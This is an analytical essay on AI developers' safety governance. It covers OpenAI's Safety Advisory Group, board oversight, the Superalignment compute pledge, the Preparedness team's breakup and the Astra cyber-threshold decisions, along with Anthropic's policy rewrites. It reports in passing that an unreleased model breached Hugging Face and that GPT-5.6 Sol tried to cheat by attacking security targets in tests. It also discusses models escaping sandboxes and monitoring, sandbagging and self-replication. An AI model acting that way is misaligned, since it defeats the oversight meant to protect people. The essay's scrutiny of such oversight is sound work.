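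The one-year term gives SAG members limited protection. Some public bodies have fixed terms so that nobody can dismiss members for an unwelcome decision. OpenAI does not state that SAG members are safe from removal during their year, and the chief executive can decline to reappoint them when it ends. Rotating the chair prevents one person from dominating the group, but it also means the chief executive regularly chooses who has the final say in it.

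OpenAI sets no minimum size for the SAG and reserves no seat on it, not even for the head of Preparedness, a post that has changed hands several times. So after a reorganization, the committee can keep its name, schedule and place in the framework while losing everyone who knows how the company tests its models. To check for this, an auditor should compare membership lists from before and after the change and look at each member's job.

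The SAG can decide a few things itself, such as whether to approve a threat model, but even these powers are hard to reconcile with Appendix B, where OpenAI makes the chief executive responsible for "all final decisions". In its 2026 document for regulators, OpenAI commits to writing down why a model's remaining risks are acceptable, informed by the SAG's recommendations "as available and appropriate". This wording leaves room for a justification written without any input from the SAG.

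### What the board's committee adds

The SAG can't stop the chief executive, so the check on an OpenAI release has to come from the board. OpenAI lets the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) demand information and review decisions, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary".

These are real powers, but directors have to know when to use them. Anthropic's chief executive and RSO must send the board each Risk Report and the criticism of it. OpenAI's chief executive has no equivalent duty to tell the SSC when he overrules the SAG. The board's power to reverse a decision is most useful before a launch, because a company can withdraw a model from its own service but cannot undo what people have already done with it or get back weights it has published. The power to delay a release would be more useful. OpenAI (2025) credited the SSC with that power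 in its update on voluntary commitments but left it out of Appendix B.

OpenAI staff can request a summary of the SAG's recommendation. An employee who compares it with the terms on which the company released the model may notice an override before a director does.

The SSC's membership shows how much a committee can change while keeping its name. When the board formed it in May 2024, Carrier Management (2024) reported that its leaders would include Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, alongside the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Altman would have helped to oversee his own decisions. That September, OpenAI turned it into an oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman left. The change was an improvement, but OpenAI did not write it into its 2025 framework, where Appendix B has no rule that keeps the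 chief executive off the committee. The company's later recapitalization also raised the question of which board the committee belongs to.

The hypothetical refusal from March would play out differently at OpenAI. If the SAG found the filters against weapons advice too weak and recommended waiting, the chief executive could release the model anyway without replacing any member of the committee. The board could reverse the decision if a director heard of it in time. At Anthropic, the chief executive would first have to find a new RSO, which takes time and is likely to attract notice. Most of the value of the RSO's veto comes from that delay and publicity.

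### Who can rewrite the rules

A company can keep a role intact and change an inconvenient rule instead. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes recommendations, but the chief executive, whom the rules are meant to restrain, decides whether to approve the changes. The board can reverse that decision.

OpenAI's cybersecurity rules came under this kind of pressure in August 2026. Under the 2025 framework, when a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt its further development until the company has specified safeguards adequate for that level. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached it. Constantin reported that OpenAI had paused work on Astra, put its largest training run on hold and stopped about two weeks of the training that prepares models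 for release. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework the same day, explaining that most of the text dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the company's systems.

The pause is strong evidence that the rule bound the company in practice. The rewrite isn't evidence of bad faith, since the framework requires OpenAI to specify new safeguards before it resumes. But the chief executive, who has to respect the halt, also has the final say over the text that will end it. A director who wants to know whether the standard has dropped should, before the chief executive approves the new safeguards, compare them with what the SAG recommended.

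Anthropic has a stricter procedure, in which the chief executive and the RSO propose a change together and the board approves it in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences. An RSO who objects can decline to propose the change, but a replacement might agree to propose it. The Trust has no veto, because "in consultation" only requires the board to hear its view.

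The procedure has not made changes rare. Five of the policy's nine versions appeared between February and July 2026. Some added protections, such as the Trust's new powers in version 3.2, while others removed some. In version 3.4, Anthropic stopped giving the complete Risk Report to every employee with regular clearance. It now promises the complete text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest, because a growing company has to keep some sensitive information in fewer hands. That reason is plausible, but fewer people can now tell whether the public version is misleading.

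The timing of a change can matter as much as its content. In version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who try to steal a model. Eight days later, it activated that standard for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that attackers were more likely to get past a model's safeguards by clever prompting than by stealing the model. The company may well be right about the threat, but it relaxed the requirement shortly before having to meet it, with the RSO in place and the amendment procedure followed.

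### How Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026

The most serious test came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic had still described the policy in version 2.2 (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund trace how the escape clause in that commitment widened. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. From 2024 it applied whenever a competitor had reached one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

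Since version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic has distinguished what it will do regardless of others, such as keeping its existing protections against weapons advice, from what it recommends to the whole industry. The old policy would have required Anthropic to protect models at higher levels of capability against theft by a government, but this is now one of the recommendations.

Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two cases. If it has a model that could automate the work of large research teams, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. Neither duty applies when several companies are close together and their safeguards are uneven,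 which is the situation that most resembles the present.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which a developer that stops alone gives up the lead and therefore the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but said it wanted to be ready.

Anthropic also had trouble with its thresholds. Version 2.2 required it to write an "affirmative case", a full argument that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals, once a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On February 10, 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but conceded that the decision was increasingly difficult and "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished both the threshold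 and the duty. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

A new threshold did not solve the problem. Anthropic redefined it in version 3.1 and again in version 3.4. The second time, the company decided that AI progress continuing at its old speed would not count, even if it would have slowed down without AI doing the research. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

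Critics accept much of this diagnosis but dispute the remedy. Williams and Freund argue that a developer that has promised to pause will face bad publicity, and possibly regulation, if it releases a dangerous model, and that an actual pause would show governments that the danger was real. In their view, publishing a report that finds the risk unacceptable and then releasing the model would have neither effect. They also worry that other companies, many of which modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will drop their own commitments without adopting the new reports. They point to modest promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability.

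Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He thinks people had wrongly come to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic never corrected that impression, and that some people will now reasonably trust its other promises less. Still, they came to view the rewrite more favorably than they had at first, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow.

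How much was lost depends on whether the old promise made a pause more likely. The November 2026 pause on general releases is evidence that Anthropic can restrain itself without a rule. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing that step, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still called a pause in AI development itself infeasible and undesirable. He described the company's measures as first steps that he hoped to formalize over time, and until then they depend on his judgment.

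The written rules may soon change again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company intends to publish a policy on how fast it develops AI. Whether the RSO has any say over that pace will depend on what Anthropic writes in the policy, and readers can check whether it names the role before assuming that the RSO's existing powers apply.

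The RSO kept the title and most of the listed powers through the rewrite. As a result, employees still knew where to report a breach, directors knew whose approval to ask about, and one person was still responsible for keeping track of the company's promises. Anthropic could have cut the post in the same document, which would have left readers to work out who had inherited each duty.

The RSO's decision did change. In January 2026, the RSO would have had to withhold approval from a model that could do an entry-level researcher's work if there was no affirmative case for its safety. In March, the RSO could approve the same model if the Risk Report explained why the benefits justified the risks. If the argument relied heavily on competitors' actions, the board and the Trust had to agree, and in February the board had already approved the rule that made this possible.

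## Following a promise when its team disappears: OpenAI's Superalignment team

A company can make a safety promise outside its framework, for instance when it announces a new team. The best-known example is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on July 5, 2023, five months before the company's first framework. It announced a team to work on superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead the team.

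OpenAI planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to run that research at scale. It gave itself four years and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

### Who made the pledge, and to whom

The post is ambiguous about whether only the team would receive the compute. OpenAI first introduces the team and dedicates the 20% to "this effort", which most naturally means the team's work. Later, it dedicates the 20% to solving the problem, calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and expects many teams to contribute.

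Leike and Sutskever, the post's listed authors, stood to benefit from the pledge. No executive in charge of the compute budget signed it. Anyone who wanted to hold a person to it in 2023 would have had to go to the chief executive, Sam Altman, arguing that "we" meant the company.

Shorter versions soon made the pledge sound bigger by leaving out "to date", which had limited it to compute OpenAI had already secured. *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (AIwire, 2023) quotes Leike writing on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years".

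### How much compute is 20%?

The amount of computing a company owes under such a promise can depend heavily on the wording. Suppose that in July 2023 a company's chips can do 100 units of computing a year, and that its capacity then doubles annually. Over four years it does 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, or 1,500 in all. It has promised 20% to a safety team.

| How the company reads its promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
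|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever it has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of its July 2023 capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of its July 2023 capacity, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| The same 20 units, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

The shortened versions of the promise suggest the largest total, but "secured to date" rules it out. OpenAI's wording fits any of the other three totals. "Secured" is also vague, because it might include chips the company had ordered but not yet received. If those chips would add another 200 units a year, every figure in the lower three rows would triple.

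A company that leaves most of the work to the fourth year gives its safety team 1 unit out of 100 in the first year. At the end of that year, its chief executive can truthfully say that the company stands by its promise, since it has three years left to keep it. If the company also spent 6 units that year on training its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, and counts that as safety work, it can report 7 units, more than the 5 that a steady pace would require.

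Leaving the compute until late may be a good-faith choice. A new team needs time to hire people and design experiments, and OpenAI planned to use the most compute once it had an automated researcher to run. But a team that cannot run its early experiments may never build that researcher, and by the fourth year the people who remember the promise may have left.

### What the team got

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune in May 2024, reported that the company had never given the Superalignment team that share. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that its share was far below 20%. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra capacity, called "flex" compute inside the company, but managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew,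 the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute.

These sources all spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike, however, said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If they are right, OpenAI wasn't giving the team 20% of that capacity every year. Their account doesn't show that OpenAI broke the slower versions of the promise, under which it owed little or nothing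 in the first year. One source said the team never learned which version applied, so it could not point to a quarter in which the company had fallen behind.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a director, voted to fire Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage went back to the team's first days. If so, OpenAI was already failing to meet its pledge while Sutskever, who co-wrote it, sat on the board.

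### The leaders leave

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. In a statement explaining his resignation, quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". On the day Leike published the statement, Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into broader research. According to Kahn, the company reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained.

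Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They emphasized testing the models OpenAI was then developing much more than theories about making future models safe. That emphasis changed the work itself as well as its place in the company, since OpenAI had created Superalignment for systems that did not yet exist.

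OpenAI made John Schulman, another cofounder, scientific lead for alignment, but he left in August. Fortune (2024) listed him among eight recent departures. It also reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that April, that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person, had left. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company and made his estimate from outside it, though the departures Fortune named are easy to check.

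McGrew and Murati, the two executives whom Kahn had linked to the refusals, announced their departures in September. Within fifteen months of the pledge, OpenAI had lost both of them, as well as the two people who wrote the pledge and the man who took over their research. Only the company and its chief executive could still be held to the pledge.

### How OpenAI restated the pledge

In July, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI planned to honor its 20% compute commitment, what steps it was taking and, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was allocating instead. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company would uphold the commitment, as NDTV (2024) reported. According to OpenAI, the compute had always been meant for safety work across the company, not for one team. Kwon gave no figure for how much the company had used, and the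 letter gave the senators no power to require one. Altman posted his own version the next day.

The pledge has now appeared in at least four forms. The latest is in *Superalignment Research Commitment*, a record by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors changes in companies' policies. On May 12, 2026, the service captured an OpenAI safety page that still described the team and its 20% pledge.

| Statement | 20% of what | Over what period | For what |
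|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | Compute "secured to date" | Four years | Superintelligence alignment |
| Reply to senators, July 2024 | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | Several years | Safety across the company |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Not stated | Safety across the company |
| Safety page, as captured in May 2026 | "Our compute" | Not stated | Superintelligence alignment, through the Superalignment team |

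OpenAI has some support for its claim that the pledge never belonged to a single team, because it said in the 2023 post that it expected many teams to contribute. The pledge's wider purpose is harder to defend, because the same post described the team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer. Work on ChatGPT therefore did not count toward the pledge in 2023, but it seems to count under the 2024 wording. That would make the 20% easier to reach without new spending.

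When OpenAI reported on its voluntary commitments in February 2025, it left out the 20% pledge. The omission proves little, because the update covered promises made at government summits and this was not one of them. But it left the pledge in neither OpenAI's frameworks nor its progress report. If the ConductAtlas capture is accurate, OpenAI was still presenting the team as part of its safety work two years after dissolving it. The most likely explanation is that nobody had the job of updating the page, which would make the pledge a clear example of an unassigned duty.

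OpenAI has not publicly withdrawn the pledge, but it has published no figures showing that it has met it. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still technically meet the pledge even if it has put off using most of the compute. To check this, an auditor would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and which projects it counts toward the 20%. The chief executive is the only person outsiders can clearly ask for this information.

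### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI has since closed two other teams with broad responsibilities. It made no numerical promise about either, so it is even harder to tell what was lost.

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how well prepared the company and the rest of the world were to handle increasingly powerful AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 and wrote in a farewell post that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. He also wrote that a group studying AI's economic effects would move under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, the remaining staff would go to various teams, and some projects would pass to a new Mission Alignment team. This was a better handover than Superalignment's, because outsiders could learn where at least part of the work had gone.

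Mission Alignment lasted less than a year and a half. Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. According to Data Phoenix, the team explained OpenAI's mission to staff and the public and helped keep the company's internal operations consistent with it. In early 2026, Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", a role studying how AI might change the world. OpenAI called this a routine reorganization and said that the team's members were doing similar work elsewhere, but did not disclose their assignments. Achiam had left OpenAI by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

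Anyone trying to trace an AGI Readiness project that went to Mission Alignment would now have to find out which of seven people took it and where that person works. Losing the duty to check the company's conduct against its mission is worse than losing any single project, because only someone with the standing to tell other teams they are falling short can carry out that duty.

### The case for dissolving safety teams

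The best argument for closing a separate safety team is that the people who build models are the ones who can make them safe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its training, began as alignment research and became a standard way to make chatbots follow instructions. It works because developers use it during training. A separate team can invent such a method, but it needs the cooperation of whoever controls the training run. Having a separate team can also encourage other staff to treat safety as somebody else's job.

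Superalignment's history supports this argument up to a point. The team had its own name, famous leaders and a public pledge, but it did not get the compute it was promised. A group inside the main research organization might have drawn on the main budget without asking for extra capacity. However, people noticed the shortfall because they could compare a separate team's share with the promise. After OpenAI spread the staff across the company, even a well-informed employee would have struggled to make that comparison.

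OpenAI took the idea further in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) described a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who received the new title of vice president of research and safety. Someone who runs both research and safety can move researchers and compute to a safety problem without negotiating with another department. But they can also settle a conflict between safety and speed before the chief executive or the board hears of it. Long-term safety work is especially at risk, since a group with a model to finish has little reason to study systems that may be years away. Spreading safety work across teams can also leave gaps between subjects, a concern Constantin raised about the reported split of the Preparedness team.

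Good evidence for embedding would be that long-term safety research received as much compute a year after a merger as before it, or that experienced safety staff stayed. Stronger evidence would be a case in which embedded staff changed a training run before an accident forced the company to act.

The closest public example came in August, less than six weeks after Chen's memo became public, when OpenAI disclosed that it had slowed down to strengthen its safeguards during training. Such safeguards do need people who work on the training itself. But the slowdown followed the Hugging Face break-in and the warning signs about Astra, so OpenAI had strong reasons to act regardless of whom the safety teams reported to.

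The evidence on staff is worse for OpenAI. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the July merger, and Sandhini Agarwal, who led AI safety teams, left the same month. Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganization. One of Axios's sources saw the wider run of executive departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders, and that may be true in some cases.

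Stan counts the merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead. With changes that frequent, no arrangement lasts long enough for a fair comparison. OpenAI could settle part of the argument by publishing how much compute its alignment research has used each year since 2023, which would also show how much of the 20% it has yet to provide.

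## Following duties when a team is split up: OpenAI's Preparedness team

Unlike the Superalignment team, OpenAI's Preparedness team once had its duties written into a safety framework. OpenAI announced that it was creating the team in an October 2023 document prepared for a government summit in Britain, which AGORA preserves as *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*. Two months later, the beta version of the framework gave the team ten duties, but the second version, released in April 2025, did not name the team. By the time OpenAI reorganized its safety work in July 2026, the team had no written duties to hand over. Tracing what happened to its work therefore requires taking each task on the 2023 list and finding who does it now.

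### Who has led the team

OpenAI has publicly named three heads of Preparedness, with a gap of about ten months before the most recent one.

| Period | Head of Preparedness | How the period ended |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning |
| Mid-2024 to spring 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | He left the role around the time the second framework appeared, and later ran OpenAI's recruiting |
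| Spring 2025 to February 2026 | Nobody publicly announced | Sam Altman, the chief executive, advertised the job in December 2025 |
| From February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro, previously at Anthropic | Unclear |

The vacancy broke no rule, because the 2025 framework neither requires the post nor gives its holder any duties. OpenAI also kept up at least some of the work. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2025, as the company's models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing and bring in outside experts. OpenAI may have had an acting head whom it never announced.

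It is unclear who is Head of Preparedness now. OpenAI listed the post in its May 2026 governance framework. Three months later, a spokesperson rebutting a report that the team was gone named only Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Naming the Head of Preparedness would have been the simplest rebuttal, so the omission is weak evidence that Scandinaro had left or that the post no longer covered all of preparedness. The spokesperson may simply have preferred to name the most senior person.

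### What OpenAI and the Financial Times agree on

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) relayed the details on August 17 in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work by subject, with separate owners for biological risk and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company called the change streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

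The next day a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet that "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin added that she should have sought OpenAI's comment before publishing.

Both accounts describe senior people responsible for separate subjects, and Constantin notes that this part is not in dispute. They differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists alongside those people. If a team is a set of people working on catastrophic risk, OpenAI is right. If it is a group with a shared list of work and one manager below the head of safety, the Financial Times is probably right, because the spokesperson described several leaders reporting to Jain and no one between them and her.

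OpenAI could settle the question by disclosing who leads the team, how many people it has and what it produced last month, but its reply includes none of this information.

The lack of a middle manager over all three subjects matters more than the team's name. In 2023, one team ran all the tests and sent one report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the leadership and the board. Now the most junior person known to oversee all three is Jain, who also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work. A July memo placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, so a warning from the cybersecurity leader probably passes through Jain and Glaese before it reaches the chief executive.

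When a team is split up, a risk can be missed because the evidence for it is divided between groups. Suppose the cybersecurity leader finds that a model can break into moderately well-defended systems, but judges this manageable because a person would have to direct it for hours. On another team, a researcher finds that the same model can work for two days without supervision. Neither finding is alarming alone, but together they mean the model could carry out an attack by itself. To recognize this, someone has to read both reports and know enough to combine them.

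OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act for long periods without direction could get past the company's sandboxing and monitoring. This "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks".

The three subjects that the spokesperson listed are exactly the three that OpenAI tracks most closely under the 2025 framework. The same framework contains five more areas that OpenAI promised to research because they might become dangerous:

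- acting for long periods without human direction;
- deliberately underperforming on safety tests;
- surviving and copying itself without human help;
- undermining the safeguards placed on it;
- helping with nuclear or radiological weapons.

OpenAI has not said who leads work on any of these. Its alignment researchers probably study some of them, since a model that fakes its test results is an alignment problem. But a company that divides a team by subject has to decide separately who is responsible for work that does not clearly belong to one subject.

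### Where each duty went

The table tracks nine of the team's original duties. "Moved" means OpenAI or a news report has identified a new owner, at least by role. "Dropped" means OpenAI no longer promises the task in its framework. "Unknown" means the task still needs doing, but OpenAI has not disclosed who is responsible for it.

| Duty | Owner in December 2023 | Owner after July 2026 | Status | Latest public sign of the work |
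|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on catastrophic risks | Preparedness team | Leaders for three subjects, under Saachi Jain | Moved | OpenAI's August statement about those leaders |
| Designing and running tests | Preparedness team | Probably the same leaders | Moved | Cybersecurity tests of the model Astra, August 2026 |
| Monitoring misuse and looking for unlisted dangers | Preparedness team | Not disclosed | Unknown | None for unlisted dangers |
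| Forecasting when models will become dangerous | Preparedness team | Not disclosed | Unknown | None published |
| Monthly report to the SAG, leadership and board | Preparedness team | Nobody | Dropped in April 2025 | A report on each model replaced it |
| Collecting proposals for safeguards | Preparedness team | Not disclosed | Unknown | New safeguards for Astra, September 2026 |
| Running safety drills | Preparedness team, when the SAG called for them | Nobody | Dropped in April 2025 | None |
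| Arranging outside audits | Preparedness team, with the Trustworthy AI team | Not disclosed | Unknown | Promise to have outside bodies test Astra, August 2026 |
| Maintaining the framework | Preparedness team | Not disclosed | Unknown | Rewrite announced in August 2026 |

Two duties moved and five have no known owner. OpenAI had already dropped the other two in April 2025, fifteen months before the split, so the reorganization did not cause their removal.

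The testing row is partly an inference. The spokesperson mentioned research leaders but not testers. Still, it would be odd if the person in charge of research on hacking skills had no say in how OpenAI measures them.

The strongest evidence that testing continued after the team was split up is the tests themselves. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, describes how OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. The testers worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so they built a new set from 20 serious flaws, made public between June and August 2026, in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser.

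Astra succeeded far more often on the new set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file. The new set includes flaws disclosed as late as August, so someone at OpenAI was still designing serious tests after the team's reported closure.

OpenAI's record on forecasting looks weaker. In a scenario OpenAI imagined in 2023, the Preparedness team gave six months' warning of a Critical model. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that tests run "over the past few days" had led it to conclude the previous night that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI may have had an earlier internal forecast, but if so, it had not finished the security controls the forecast called for, since it had to pause some work on the model to put them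 in place.

The loss of safety drills matters more now than it did in 2025. OpenAI replaced the drills with continuous attacks on its own safeguards, which can find holes in software but do not give people practice in responding to an emergency.

Under the new monitoring rules OpenAI described on August 18, the most urgent alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Since the alert itself may take 30 minutes, a dangerous run could continue for about an hour. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the halt as immediate, which makes the rule sound stricter than it is.

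Three teams share the decision, and OpenAI does not specify which of them pauses the run if they disagree. A drill would expose this kind of problem with little effort. Still, the rule names teams and gives them a deadline, which OpenAI's 2025 framework never does. The rule appeared in a company post as a description of current practice, and it would bind future managers more firmly if OpenAI put it in the next version of the framework.

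### Whether the framework still stopped anything

The Astra decisions came within weeks of the reported split, and OpenAI documented them unusually well. They came after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems and, separately, a different model, Astra, neared the Critical threshold.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face breach | Stopped research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access; later resumed them case by case | The breach |
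| After the Hugging Face breach | Paused some training of its newest models for two weeks | The breach |
| August 7 | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused work on it that fell short of new security controls | The framework's threshold |
| August 18 | Disclosed that its largest planned training run was on hold | Both events |
| August 28 | Restarted the large training run it had paused | New safety and security requirements were in place |
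| September 1 | Placed Astra at Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | The framework's threshold |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | Its own judgment that the safeguards were sufficient |

The two-week pause is poor evidence about the framework, which has no rule about what to do after a break-in. Any company whose software had just attacked another company would probably have stopped to fix it.

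The August 7 measures are better evidence, because OpenAI tied them directly to the threshold. It extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, while for other advanced models it required monitoring only in training and testing. It also reported that the stricter standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The published threshold therefore still changed what OpenAI's engineers could do after the company had reorganized the people who used to watch for it.

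It is harder to judge how strictly OpenAI followed its rule. The rule calls for halting further development of a Critical model, but on August 7 OpenAI halted only the Astra work that did not meet its new controls. Eleven days later, some Astra training and tests were running under those controls, while many others remained paused.

OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and it could cite that in its defense. But in its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI said it had treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it. By that practice, the duty to halt began on August 7.

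A better defence is that the duty ends when OpenAI has specified adequate standards, even if it has not finished applying them everywhere. OpenAI had listed new controls by then, including isolated test environments and tighter protection of the model's weights. Outsiders cannot check whether those controls amounted to a Critical standard, because OpenAI has published the safeguards it used for Astra but not the level they had to reach.

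In tests OpenAI reported, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in twelve still got past the refusals, though OpenAI has further layers of protection behind them. Nobody outside the company knows whether a lower refusal rate, such as 85%, would have been enough.

OpenAI also tested whether the model would break rules on its own. It gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security system that a model could attack to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is reassuring, but the test was a simulation, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

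*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, had identified this weakness more than a year earlier. It objected that the passages on safeguards mostly give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment", and singled out the cybersecurity thresholds as a worry. The Astra case supports the first objection. OpenAI promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard it wrote itself, and in September it announced that, by its own assessment, its safeguards met that standard.

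The threshold was still useful because OpenAI had to decide in public whether Astra had crossed a line described in advance. OpenAI decided that it had, and limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with defenders to get wider access later. The release came 27 days after the first warning.

In its posts of August 7, August 18 and September 1, OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and mentioned neither the SAG nor the chief executive's decision, though its framework requires or assumes both before a release of this kind. The SAG may have reviewed everything properly, and a director could find out by asking when it saw the results.

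### The update that came too late

OpenAI had expected to revise its framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not published the revision when it placed Astra at that level. The 2025 framework describes security controls for High models in some detail but leaves those for Critical models to be worked out later. OpenAI therefore had to set the Critical standard in the same month that it had a finished, commercially valuable model that needed to meet it. Had the company written the standard in the spring, it would have done so without knowing what threshold Astra could meet.

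The framework also commits OpenAI to "review and potentially update" it at least once a year. The second version is dated April 15, 2025, so the review was due by mid-April 2026. OpenAI did not promise to announce the result, and it may have done the review privately.

Four months later the company considered the text outdated, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. If OpenAI held the spring review, the reviewers either missed that the text was outdated or saw it and did not act in time. If OpenAI skipped the review, it broke a promise that the 2025 text had not made anyone in particular responsible for keeping.

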